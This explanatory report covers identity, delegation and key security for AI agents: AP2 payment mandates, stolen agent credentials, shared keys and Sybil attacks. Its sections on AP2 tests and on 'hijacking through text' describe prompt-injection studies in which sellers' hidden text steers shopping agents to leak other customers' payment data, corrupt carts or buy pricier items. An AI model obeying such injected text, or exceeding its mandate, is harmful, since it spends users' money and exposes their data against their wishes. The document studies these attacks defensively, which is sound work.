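AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It forbids language models in the Trusted Surface and requires deterministic code for all verification. But to stop an agent from approving several purchases under one open mandate, it relies on the agent not to present the mandate again until it has received a rejection. A dishonest agent could ignore that rule, so sellers and credential providers need their own records of which mandates an agent has used.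 Aviv and colleagues list this record-keeping among the security requirements for verifiers.

The signature on a user's mandate may also be someone else's. AP2 accepts mandates signed by an "agent provider" if the provider is on the verifier's list of trusted companies. The signature then proves only that the provider reports Ana's consent. Lampson and colleagues have a separate operator for this, called quoting. They note that when A quotes B, B may never have said it, since A could be mistaken or lying.

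### Tests of AP2

Researchers have attacked AP2 agents without breaking this cryptography. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of the protocol, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with ordinary product listings, the agent never ranked an unexpected product first. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the result clearly contradicted the user's request.

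In the third condition, the user was the attacker and typed prompts to try to extract other customers' payment details. Two of the ten trials exposed another customer's data. The study was small, covered a single shopping task, and measured rankings rather than purchases. A user who was present would still have had to approve the cart.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. In the test scenarios, the user is honest and a seller writes hostile text into product descriptions.

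| Attack | What the seller's text aims to do | Gemini model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Make the agent look up another customer's payment methods | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Branded Whisper | Corrupt the cart, for example with an extra item or a higher price | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Selection Whisper | Steer the agent to a more expensive product with a claim about stock or product history | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

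Louck and colleagues reworded the hostile text over three rounds to make it more effective, and the rates for the first two attacks come from the last round. In the first round, Vault Whisper succeeded in 32% of scenarios and Branded Whisper in 14%. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, not what an average dishonest seller would. Neither study measured how often a real customer would notice the problem before approving a purchase.

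Vault Whisper works because the sample wallet accepts whatever email address the agent gives it. The lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no mandate can constrain it. An ordinary access check in the wallet would prevent the leak, as Louck and colleagues acknowledge, so this is more a flaw in the sample software than a limit of signed mandates. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug.

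Against Branded Whisper, constraints help a lot if someone fills them in. Google's sample agent for customers who are present leaves them empty, and an empty list never produces a violation. The sample agent for absent customers does set permitted payees and a price range. Louck and colleagues took the successful attacks on 27 models and ran the results through AP2's own constraint checks:

- The list of permitted payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the payment.
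- A price ceiling at the requested amount stopped all 534 inflated prices. The attacker had raised a $349 item to $401.35.
- The price ceiling let through all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed.

Louck and colleagues propose catching the extra items by comparing the signed cart with a saved copy of the listing the agent saw. The comparison uses only arithmetic and identifier matching, so clever wording can't change its result.

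### Within the limits, against the purpose

Selection Whisper is the most troubling of the three, because every document in the chain is correct. The seller claims, for example, that the cheaper drive has been discontinued and that a more expensive one replaces it. The agent acts on this claim and buys the expensive drive at its advertised price. If Ana wanted the $120 drive and set a $200 limit, an order for the $190 replacement satisfies every constraint. In the tests, the proposed cart checks accepted all 68 carts that this attack produced, as they were designed to.

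A verifier can only compare a purchase with the constraints that someone wrote down, so the AP2 specification overstates what constraints do when it describes them as a way to verify that a purchase matches "the User's intent". Aviv and colleagues say that enforcing constraints doesn't assume they represent what the user wanted. For example, a $190 purchase is within Ana's $200 limit, but she didn't mean the limit as an instruction to spend that much.

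Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user for confirmation whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases where the user had stated no budget. None of the eight with a stated budget triggered a prompt, because the rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. They say a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. But as they describe the rule, a seller could steer Ana from $120 to $190 under her $200 limit without triggering a prompt.

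How often the attack works depends heavily on the model. Its success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 versions of Google's models, and was 41.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude often checked the claim with the seller or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. So models can learn to verify a seller's claims. But the seller and the credential provider receive the same valid mandates whichever model did the shopping.

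The same problem arises outside payments. An agent with permission to read Ana's files can read the wrong ones, and an agent allowed to "negotiate on her behalf" can negotiate badly. A chain of grants shows that Ana allowed a type of action, but she may still object to a particular action of that type.

### Chains of three or more links

In theory, chains can be any length. "Speaks for" carries over from link to link, and limited grants can too, as long as the verifier can tell whether each grant is narrower than the one before it. This is easy with dollar amounts, but it is much harder to decide whether "book travel for the Lisbon meeting" is narrower than "manage my calendar", especially if two companies wrote the grants in different formats.

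In their April 2026 survey, Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one delegation well but not several, and that no deployed standard covers verifying longer chains. OAuth's token exchange extension lets one actor claim sit inside another, so a token can list the earlier agents. But services must base their decision on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as background information. The list is useful for a later investigation, but it doesn't give the seller the $500 and $200 limits to compare.

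AP2 does not yet cover Ana's sub-agent either. According to its specification, one shopping agent could in principle pass mandates to another, but this is outside the scope of version 0.2.

One proposal, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), defines a delegation chain that runs from a user to an agent, then to a sub-agent, then to a service. Each link is a separate grant. The document is an individual submission to the IETF from August 2026 and has no formal standing there. It offers a vocabulary and a list of gaps but doesn't specify a protocol that two companies could implement.

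Sharif, whose company works on security for AI agents, also reports a survey of more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. By his count, 99.4% of them had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. He has a commercial interest in the result, but if the figure is roughly right, most of these servers couldn't check even one link.

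Companies that already work together can agree on a format and check chains of any length, but in late 2026 a seller that receives a three-link chain from strangers has no common standard for checking it. The safest option is often to shorten the chain. Lampson and colleagues justify the handoff rule partly by observing that an agent could ask the person it speaks for to make the statement directly. Similarly, the sub-agent could ask Ana, or a server that acts for her, for a grant in its own name for a $300 drive. That takes longer, and someone has to be available to answer, but the seller then has only one grant to check, and Ana has a chance to say that she wanted the $120 drive.

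## What if the key is stolen or the agent is hijacked?

Suppose Acme's agent has behaved well for months, and today a recipient gets a signed request for a dataset that nobody at Acme wanted. The signature is valid, the key is on Acme's list, and the certificate names the right company. Someone could have stolen the key, or someone could have hijacked the agent.

If the key is stolen, the thief can sign with a copy on another machine, even while Acme's agent is switched off. If the agent is hijacked, an attacker controls what it does without taking the key, for example by planting text for it to read, and Acme's own software signs the result. The verifier runs the same calculation in both cases. Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same key and message, so a thief and a hijacked agent sending the same message would send identical bytes.

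Acme can stop a key thief by switching to a new key that the thief can't get. That won't stop an attacker who has hijacked the agent, because the agent would sign the attacker's next message with the new key.

### The OpenClaw theft

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their messages and calendars. In February 2026, an infostealer (malware that copies passwords and other sensitive files) stole one user's OpenClaw files. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks such malware, found the infection. Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials* dates it to 13 February, citing the news site BleepingComputer.

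| File | Contents | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | Gateway token, email address, location of the agent's files | Connect to the agent from outside if its network port is open, or pose as the user's client program |
| device.json | The device's public and private keys | Sign as the user's device, and perhaps get past checks for trusted devices and into encrypted logs or linked cloud services |
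| soul.md | Instructions that define the agent's behaviour | Learn how the agent acts and how much access it has |

The malware also took memory files, which probably contained private messages and daily logs. The last column gives Hudson Rock's assessment of the risk. The company reports no actual misuse.

The token and the private key are more useful to a thief together than separately. When a client program connects to the gateway, the part of the software that accepts connections, the gateway first sends a nonce. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the client must sign this nonce and reply with the signature, the token and the device's public key. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier reply, but someone with both files can sign each new nonce.

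The instructions and memory files could make an impersonation more convincing. A thief who loaded them into another copy of OpenClaw would have an agent that signs with the right key, follows the same instructions and has notes on earlier conversations. If a suspicious contact asked what they and the original agent had discussed last week, the copy might well answer correctly.

The malware used a general routine that collects files by extension and folder name. It had no module for OpenClaw and wasn't aimed at agents. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer in use since 2018. One infection doesn't show how common such thefts are, but it does show that an agent's private key, if kept in an ordinary file, is exposed to malware that criminals already use for other purposes. Hudson Rock expects malware developers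 to add modules for agents soon.

### The exposed credentials at Moltbook

A thief can also get credentials from a service that many agents use. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained API tokens for 1.5 million agents, along with codes for registering agents and claiming ownership of them.

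These were access tokens, and Wiz lists no private signing keys among the exposed data. But anyone with a token could post and send messages as the agent. Some agents had also sent each other OpenAI API keys in private messages, which were in the same database, so Moltbook's mistake exposed OpenAI accounts too.

The database also left agents open to hijacking. Wiz confirmed by testing that an outsider could edit existing posts. Agents read those posts, so an attacker could have inserted instructions for them into a post by an account they already followed. Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, blocked access to the table of tokens, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44. During those 75 minutes, an attacker who had not already stolen a token could still try to hijack agents.

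Moltbook closed the last hole less than three hours after Wiz reported the problem, but that didn't cancel any tokens already copied. To cancel those, Moltbook would have had to replace the tokens, a step that doesn't appear in Wiz's timeline of the fixes.

### When the stolen key belongs to an issuer

Someone who steals an agent's key can pose as that agent, or as anyone the issuer vouches for if they steal the issuer's key instead. Microsoft had an issuer's key stolen in 2023, and the victims were email users, not AI agents.

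When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system signs a token, and the mail service opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained one of the signing keys and used it to sign its own tokens. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Secretary of Commerce. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

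The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company published its consumer and business keys at a shared address and supplied a software library for checking signatures. The library checked the signature mathematically but didn't check whether the key had authority over the account. The mail system's developers assumed it did both. In Lampson's terms, the key "spoke for" Microsoft only about consumer accounts, but the mail system also accepted it for government mailboxes.

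Nobody has established how the key got out. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including one that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it added a correction saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft still suspects that operational errors let the key leave its secure environment.

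### The window between theft and revocation

A thief can use a copied key until verifiers stop accepting it. The Board's dates show where the time went in Microsoft's case:

| Stage | Dates in 2023 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the first known access until a victim noticed | 15 May to 15 June | 31 days |
| From then until Microsoft invalidated the key | 15 to 24 June | 9 days |
| From then until Microsoft had cleared stored credentials | 24 to 27 June | 3 days |

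After invalidating the key, Microsoft also cleared cached login data from some of its systems to disable every credential derived from the key, though it believed the group was already shut out. The first date could be later than the true one, since the logs typically went back only 30 days. The theft itself may have happened much earlier, perhaps during an intrusion by the same group in 2021, but Microsoft has no specific evidence for that.

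Detection took most of the 43 days. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a licence with more detailed logs and had written its own rule to search them for unusual access. Revoking the key immediately after that would have saved at most 12 days.

Short-lived keys limit the damage even if nobody detects the theft. If a key expires after time *L* and a thief copies it when its age is *a*, the thief can use it for *L* − *a*. A thief who copies a 24-hour key at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average.

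Replacing keys often works only if the thief can't get the next key. Some companies use a system called SPIRE to issue credentials to their programs. As Otsuka and colleagues describe, SPIRE first checks properties of the program requesting a credential, such as the software image it runs from and the cloud machine it runs on. A thief using a copied credential on another computer would fail this check at renewal. Malware that stays on the agent's machine and can read the agent's files could copy each new key as it arrives.

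Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them after this process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It also had no automatic alert for old keys, so its systems still accepted this one seven years after its creation. An outage like that gives a company a reason to put off replacing keys, but a stronger reason to automate the process, as Microsoft had already done for its business keys.

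Revocation still matters for keys that haven't expired. Acme can remove a stolen key from its list within minutes, but a verifier with a saved copy of the list will keep accepting the key until it fetches the list again. If the verifier refreshes hourly, the thief can use the key for up to an extra hour. Revoking a key may also block legitimate copies of the agent that share it, a problem discussed in the next section.

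### Why the date on a signature doesn't help

After a theft, Acme might want to cancel only what the thief signed. Suppose the thief copied the key on Wednesday, and on Thursday Acme tells recipients to reject everything signed since Wednesday morning. On Friday a message arrives with a valid signature and Monday's date.

Acme's agent may have signed the message on Monday, before the key was stolen, or the thief could have signed it an hour ago and backdated it to Monday, since the signer chooses the date.

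Signers can also put a future date on a proof. Using that proof later shows only that the sender has the proof, not that they have the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes signed proofs on a bank computer, dates them ahead, and copies them to another machine. The employee can use them later without the key and get around the bank's audit controls.

To establish when someone made a signature, the verifier needs evidence that the signer doesn't control:

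- An unpredictable nonce from the verifier shows that the signature is no older than the nonce. This defeats the bank employee, who can't sign a value that the server hasn't yet sent.
- A record kept by someone else shows that the signature already existed when that party recorded it. The public log in Red Hat's system can serve this purpose.

If the verifier sends the nonce and a trusted log later records the signature, the signing took place between those two times. If the log recorded the signature before the theft, the thief can't have made it. If the message dated Monday was in such a log by Monday evening, the recipient can accept it as Acme's. The recipient can also rely on its own record of when the message arrived, but an outsider has less reason to believe that record.

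All this assumes that Acme knows when the theft happened. Microsoft, for example, doesn't know when its key was stolen. If Acme knows only that the theft happened at some point this year, even a perfect log can't show that a message from March was signed before the theft.

For the same reason, a verifier should compare a key's expiry time with its own clock, not with the date in the message. Otherwise a thief could keep using an expired key by backdating messages.

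### Keeping the key in hardware

The malware in the OpenClaw case could copy the private key because the key was stored in a file. Acme could instead keep its key in a security chip or a separate signing device. The agent's software sends the message or its digest to the hardware, which returns a signature and has no command that outputs the private key. Malware that collects files would then get nothing it could sign with, though attacks on secure hardware exist, and a later section covers them.

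Malware running on the machine may still get signatures from the chip. Fett and colleagues describe this limit for web applications, where an attacker who can run code inside the application can't export a protected key but can obtain new signatures while the application is online and use them from another device. Keeping the key in hardware still shortens the time an attacker can sign. An attacker who depends on the chip has to stop when Acme removes the malware, while a thief with a copied key can use it until verifiers reject it.

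An attacker may still have usable signatures and tokens after the malware is removed. They may have stockpiled signatures with future dates, which verifiers can prevent by requiring nonces. They may also have used the agent's access to obtain new tokens tied to their own key. Those tokens work even when the victim's machine is off, so the service that issued them has to cancel them separately.

Even hardware that works perfectly does not protect against hijacking. Suppose an attacker's text leads Acme's model to write "Send me the dataset now" to a hospital that Acme has never dealt with. Acme's software hashes the message and sends the digest to the chip. The chip signs these 256 bits, which look as random as the digest of any honest message. Sending the chip the whole text would not help, because the chip has no record of what Acme wanted.

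A device with its own screen can display the message and wait for a person to press a button before signing. This helps with a large weekly payment but is impractical for an agent that signs thousands of messages a day.

A token vault offers similar protection in software. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, the vault keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. When the agent needs to call a service, the vault either makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. Malware that copies the agent's files therefore gets no lasting credential. But a hijacked agent can still use the vault for any call it is allowed to make.

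### Tokens bound to a key

The Moltbook tokens were dangerous because anyone who had one could use it. DPoP, the protocol by Fett and colleagues, ties each token to a key pair:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and signs its request for a token.
2. The server issues a token that is linked to the public key.
3. Each time the software uses the token, it signs a new proof. The proof contains the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
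4. The receiving service checks the proof, and checks that the public key is the one linked to the token.

A stolen token is then useless without the private key. This protects against leaks from places that store or receive tokens but not private keys, such as server logs and databases.

Requiring agents to sign proofs as well as present tokens would have helped at Moltbook, provided the private keys stayed on the agents' own machines. An attacker who only read the database would have found the tokens but not the keys needed to sign proofs. The open write access would still have been a serious problem, because an attacker might have used it to replace an agent's registered public key.

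DPoP would have helped the OpenClaw user much less, because the malware took the token and the private key from the same machine. Tying a token to a key helps only if a thief has trouble getting both, which is a good reason to combine DPoP with a hardware key. Someone who steals only the token then can't use it, and malware can't copy the key for use elsewhere.

A hijacked agent has the token, the key and permission to use them, so its proofs pass verification. The proofs don't cover the body of the request, but signing the body wouldn't help when the agent itself wrote what the attacker wanted.

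### Hijacking through text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Acme's engineers may tell the model to clean a dataset and ignore any commands inside it, but the model cannot reliably distinguish their instructions from text in the dataset. If a comment in the dataset looks enough like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

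Keeping the key away from the model doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending signed messages. If ordinary software signs whatever the model writes, an attacker who controls the text doesn't need the key. An older name for this is the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the wrong target.

Hostile text doesn't always work, but an attacker can try many times. In Louck, Dvir and Stulman's tests of shopping agents, a seller's false claims swayed the most resistant model in 1.2% of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 100 attempts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70).

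Since the key works as intended throughout a hijacking, the defence has to limit what the agent can do with it. Acme could put a program between the model and the key that signs only requests to organisations on an approved list. The hospital isn't on the list, so the program would refuse to sign the request, whatever text had persuaded the agent to make it. A hijacked agent could still send a bad request to an approved organisation, and the limits in a grant have the same weakness.

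Many agents have wider permissions than they need. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent that logs in to a Model Context Protocol server typically gets access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each. Text that hijacks an agent while it reads a calendar could therefore also make it use a file-sending tool on the same server. The call to that tool contains no verifiable link to the user's consent, which makes it harder to work out afterwards who authorised what.

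Shorter key lifetimes don't help when an agent is hijacked, because it is still the rightful holder and receives each new key. Revoking the key can stop the agent, but Acme then has to find the hostile text before restarting the agent. If the agent saved that text to its memory, it would load the text again after a restart, even with a new key.

### Telling theft and hijacking apart

The recipient of a bad message can't tell whether the key was stolen or the agent was hijacked, but Acme may be able to if its signing system records every signature it makes. A valid signature missing from a complete record suggests that someone copied the key. Microsoft found a similar clue in June 2023, when it saw tokens that only its own identity system should have issued, but that the system had not issued.

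If the signature is in the record, Acme's own system made it. Acme then has to look at what the agent read before it wrote the message, and check the machine for malware. An attacker who can edit the record could mislead Acme, so Acme should keep the record somewhere the agent can't write to.

A recipient who doubts a request can ask Acme whether it is genuine, but should do so by calling a person or using another channel that the agent doesn't control. If the recipient asks the agent, a thief or a hijacked agent can reply "Yes, please go ahead" with another valid signature.

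## What if many copies of an agent share one key?

Suppose Acme runs 1,000 copies of its data-cleaning agent, and all of them sign with the same private key. Every message verifies under the same public key, so a recipient could easily mistake the 1,000 copies for one agent. A recipient could just as easily mistake one agent for 1,000, because Mallory can generate 1,000 key pairs and use them all for a single agent.

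### How common are shared credentials?

Most of the available figures on key sharing come from companies that sell security or management software for agents, and the figures disagree. One of these companies, Gravitee (2026), surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders. According to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*, 46% of them still authenticate agents with shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite 45.6%, which is so close that it may also come from Gravitee and therefore may not be independent confirmation.

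A survey by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA gives a very different impression. It covered 202 enterprise IT and security leaders, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% said they require a unique identity for each agent and enforce the rule. Another 32.2% said they have the rule but enforce it inconsistently, and only 3% said their agents share or inherit credentials.

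The gap probably comes partly from differences in the questions, since a company can list each agent under a separate name and still let them all call a service with one API key. The respondents may also have overestimated their own security. Although 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, only 33% limited agents to the access they needed.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that organisations most often authenticate agents with static API keys, usernames and passwords, and shared service accounts. Only 21% of the organisations in its survey keep a real-time registry of their agents, so many of the others may not know how many copies use a given credential. Sharing is clearly common, but nobody has a reliable percentage, and these figures don't separate private signing keys from other credentials.

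### Which copy made the promise?

Acme licenses a collection of medical scans to one customer at a time. Copy 12 promises a hospital an exclusive licence for the year. A minute later, copy 700 promises the same licence to an insurer. Both signatures are valid, and neither customer can detect the conflict from its own message. Even if a message includes the text "copy 12", any of the 1,000 copies could have signed it.

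Copies can also conflict because they have different instructions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine two copies of Claude, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The copies have identical weights, yet it is hard to predict whether they would cooperate or compete. If they shared a key, an airline could receive both bookings with valid signatures and would have no obvious reason to refuse either.

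Acme can prevent the double licence by making each copy reserve the scans in a shared database before the signing software signs anything. The database must accept only one reservation even if two copies ask at the same moment, just as a website must accept each nonce only once. The hospital can't tell from the signature whether Acme does this. If exclusivity matters to the hospital, it could insist on a public register of licences that other buyers also consult.

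Otsuka and colleagues note that agents may keep no memory between sessions by default. A copy that answers the hospital on Tuesday may have no record of Monday's promise to pay, so it could say that Acme owes nothing without lying. The hospital should therefore keep the signed promise and send it back. Any copy can check its signature against Acme's public key, even without a record of the conversation.

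A shared key is convenient here because it ties the promise to Acme rather than to a process that may have stopped running overnight. But the new copy may still lack the authority to deliver the scans.

### Twenty hijacked copies among 1,000

Suppose attackers have hijacked 20 of Acme's 1,000 copies, and all the copies send messages equally often. The numbers are only an illustration. If *h* is the share of hijacked copies, a recipient that has *n* independent exchanges meets at least one hijacked copy with probability

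1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With *h* = 0.02, a single exchange carries a 2% risk. After 50 exchanges the probability is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

A recipient that notices a bad message can block the key, but that cuts off the 980 sound copies along with the 20 hijacked ones. Acme would cause the same disruption by revoking the key. A customer that depends on the service might reasonably prefer to accept the 2% risk.

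Separate keys would let the recipient block a single copy and learn more from a good record. Suppose a hijacked copy misbehaves at random in half of its exchanges. After five good exchanges with a copy that has its own key, the probability that this copy is hijacked falls from 2% to about 0.06%, assuming nobody has hijacked it since. With a shared key, the five exchanges may have been with five different copies, and the next message still has a 2% chance of coming from a hijacked one.

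The 64% figure depends on each exchange reaching a copy at random and on the risks being independent. With hostile text, the risks may not be independent. If every copy reads the same web page each morning, and on one day in 50 the page contains text that hijacks them all, the average risk per exchange is still 2%. But a recipient that has all 50 exchanges on one day has a 98% chance of meeting no hijacked copies and a 2% chance of meeting only hijacked copies. Separate keys wouldn't help on that day, because the recipient would have to block all 1,000.

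### One operator with many keys

In a Sybil attack, one attacker uses many identities to pass as many parties. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed how hard the attack is to prevent. He notes that a hash of a public key makes a good identity in that nobody can forge it and it persists from one conversation to the next. However, two such identities may still belong to the same party.

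Douceur considers a network with no central authority to vouch for newcomers. The only direct way for two parties to prove they are distinct is to perform a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. He proves four limits on this approach:

- The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with *ρ* times that participant's resources can therefore present *ρ* identities. A data centre with the power of 1,000 laptops can pass as 1,000 laptops.
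- The tests must all happen at the same time. Otherwise one attacker can take them one after another, and there is no limit to the number of identities.
- If *q* accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can get a different group to vouch for each of its identities. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers per newcomer, it can present 100.

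Douceur concludes that large networks can't realistically meet the conditions needed to rule out the attack, so they need some trusted authority. The authority may be implicit. For example, a system that identifies computers by internet address relies on the bodies that allocate addresses.

World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, claims that a few individuals used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens and distort engagement figures on Moltbook, the social network whose database leaked. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes the claim from World's launch of its own remedy, so this is a vendor's account. The product lets a verified person attach proof to their agents that a unique human is behind them. A website could then limit what each person does, however many keys they have, without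 learning who they are. This makes World the trusted authority, and a person could presumably still lend their proof to someone else.

### Ten endorsements

Suppose a recipient asks for references and gets ten signed messages praising Acme. If all ten were signed with the same key, they should count as one witness, because a single copy of the agent could have written them all.

Suppose a favourable reference is three times as likely if Acme is reliable as if it isn't. Ten independent references would multiply the odds that Acme is reliable by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while ten repetitions of one reference would multiply them by only 3. References signed with ten different keys may be no better than repetitions, since one operator could hold all the keys. Konjevod, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, points out that anyone who can create counterfeit identities can also give them fake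 reputations.

Now suppose that certificates prove the ten keys belong to ten unrelated companies, but every company runs the same model. Their agents may still make the same mistake. Suppose each agent wrongly approves a corrupted dataset 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will approve it once in ten billion cases. But if the corruption exploits a flaw in the shared weights in 8% of cases, and every copy then misses the corruption, all ten will approve the dataset at least 8% of the time, so asking ten agents is hardly safer than asking one.

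The 8% is invented, and the real overlap will depend on the task and on how much the agents' instructions differ. In Louck, Dvir and Stulman's shopping tests, the success of a seller's false claims depended heavily on the model, which gives some reason to expect overlap. A recipient who wants a second opinion would do better to ask an agent that runs a different model, or to inspect a sample of the data.

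### A key for every copy

Acme can keep one parent key and use it only to certify other keys. Each copy generates its own key pair when it starts. Acme then signs a certificate for the copy's public key with the parent key, and the recipient checks the signatures on both the certificate and the message. The recipient can block copy 12 and continue to deal with the other 999. If the recipient saves the certificate along with the message, it can still show that copy 12's promise came from Acme after copy 12 has been shut down.

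The certificate is only Acme's statement, though. Acme could certify ten keys for one process to produce ten references, or install the same supposedly individual key in 50 copies. Anyone who steals the parent key can certify as many new copies as they like.

One compromise is to give each group of copies its own key. If Acme uses groups of 50, it needs 20 keys rather than 1,000. If all 20 hijacked copies are in one group, perhaps because they read the same customer's files, blocking that group's key cuts off 30 sound copies instead of 980. But if each group contains one hijacked copy, the recipient has to block all 20 keys and again loses 980 sound copies, so it makes sense to group copies by what they read.

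SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is a set of standards for automatically giving running programs their own credentials. SPIRE, the software described in the previous section, issues these credentials as short-lived certificates or signed tokens. Thousands of copies of an agent can get them without anyone enrolling each one by hand. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature option for authenticating agents, and note that HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used product for storing secrets, now supports it directly.

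They also describe its main limitation, which is that it "authenticates the container and not the content", so the recipient learns only that a recognised program is running. SPIFFE doesn't set permissions either. How well it separates copies depends on Acme, which can register all 1,000 under one name. Each copy may still have its own key, but a recipient that records only the name will treat the copies as one agent.

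Neither method stops an operator from copying an agent along with its credentials. Anyone with the weights can run them many times, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. If the key is kept in one computer's security chip, a duplicate on another computer can't sign with it.

But one computer can run many copies that all use its chip, and a rich operator can buy many computers. A copy that moves to another server, as often happens in cloud computing, needs a new key and a new certificate. The recipient also needs evidence, usually from the manufacturer, that the key is in a chip. Douceur noted that EMBASSY, an early platform that built keys into devices, could hinder Sybil attacks, but only for people who trusted the company behind it.

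Giving each copy a key that no other copy could use wouldn't have prevented the double licence. The hospital and the insurer could have used the signatures to tell that copy 12 made one promise and copy 700 the other, but only after comparing their messages.

### The case for not counting copies

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think the law should avoid having to decide where one AI agent ends and another begins. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty reaches the system that caused the harm.

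They explain the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. How many agents we should count therefore depends on how their goals are related, and we can't learn that from the keys or the weights.

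Their solution is a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans own it and AI systems run it:

1. A public registry lists the A-corp, its owners and its public keys.
2. An AI manager receives the owner key, which can authorise anything the A-corp may legally do.
3. The manager gives other copies limited tokens. One copy might inspect network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100.
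4. A bank or seller checks the signature and the limits against the registry.
5. If the check passes, the action is legally the A-corp's. It can't escape liability by arguing that one copy exceeded its role, because the copy has no separate legal existence.

Responsibility then follows what they call "key possession and delegation". This works well for promises. If Acme's agents belonged to an A-corp, the A-corp would owe both the hospital and the insurer, and whichever didn't get the scans could claim damages. The debt would outlast copy 12, whether or not the copy that answered on Tuesday remembered it. The proposal also makes Sybil attacks harder, because every A-corp needs an owner on record and money to register.

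The copies still have individual tokens, so investigators could trace a bad action to one of them. Arbel and colleagues drop only the attempt to decide which copies are "the same" agent.

They expect the thick problem to solve itself. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad powers to a copy with different goals may lose everything, so it has a reason to give control only to copies that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly run out of resources, and those that survive behave more and more like single agents.

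This part of the argument is more speculative because it assumes that AI managers respond sensibly to the threat of losing assets. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can see language models react to legal penalties, but it does not test a running company. Selection also works by letting badly organised A-corps fail, and their customers would bear some of the losses.

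The registry doesn't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, partly because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They want the law eventually to require agents to present A-corp credentials when taking significant actions, and businesses to check those credentials.

### If someone steals the owner key

Under the proposal, the A-corp can cancel a stolen token while the other copies keep working. A stolen owner key is harder to deal with, because the thief could spend the A-corp's money, cancel every legitimate copy's token and issue new ones. Someone who doesn't depend on that key must be able to replace it, presumably the human owner acting through the registry.

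It is less clear who should pay for what the thief has already done. Arbel and colleagues write that once the system attributes an action to the A-corp, "that is the end of the story". They are describing a manager that trusted the wrong AI, and don't discuss an outsider who copies the owner key. Applied to theft, the rule would make the A-corp pay for everything the thief signed.

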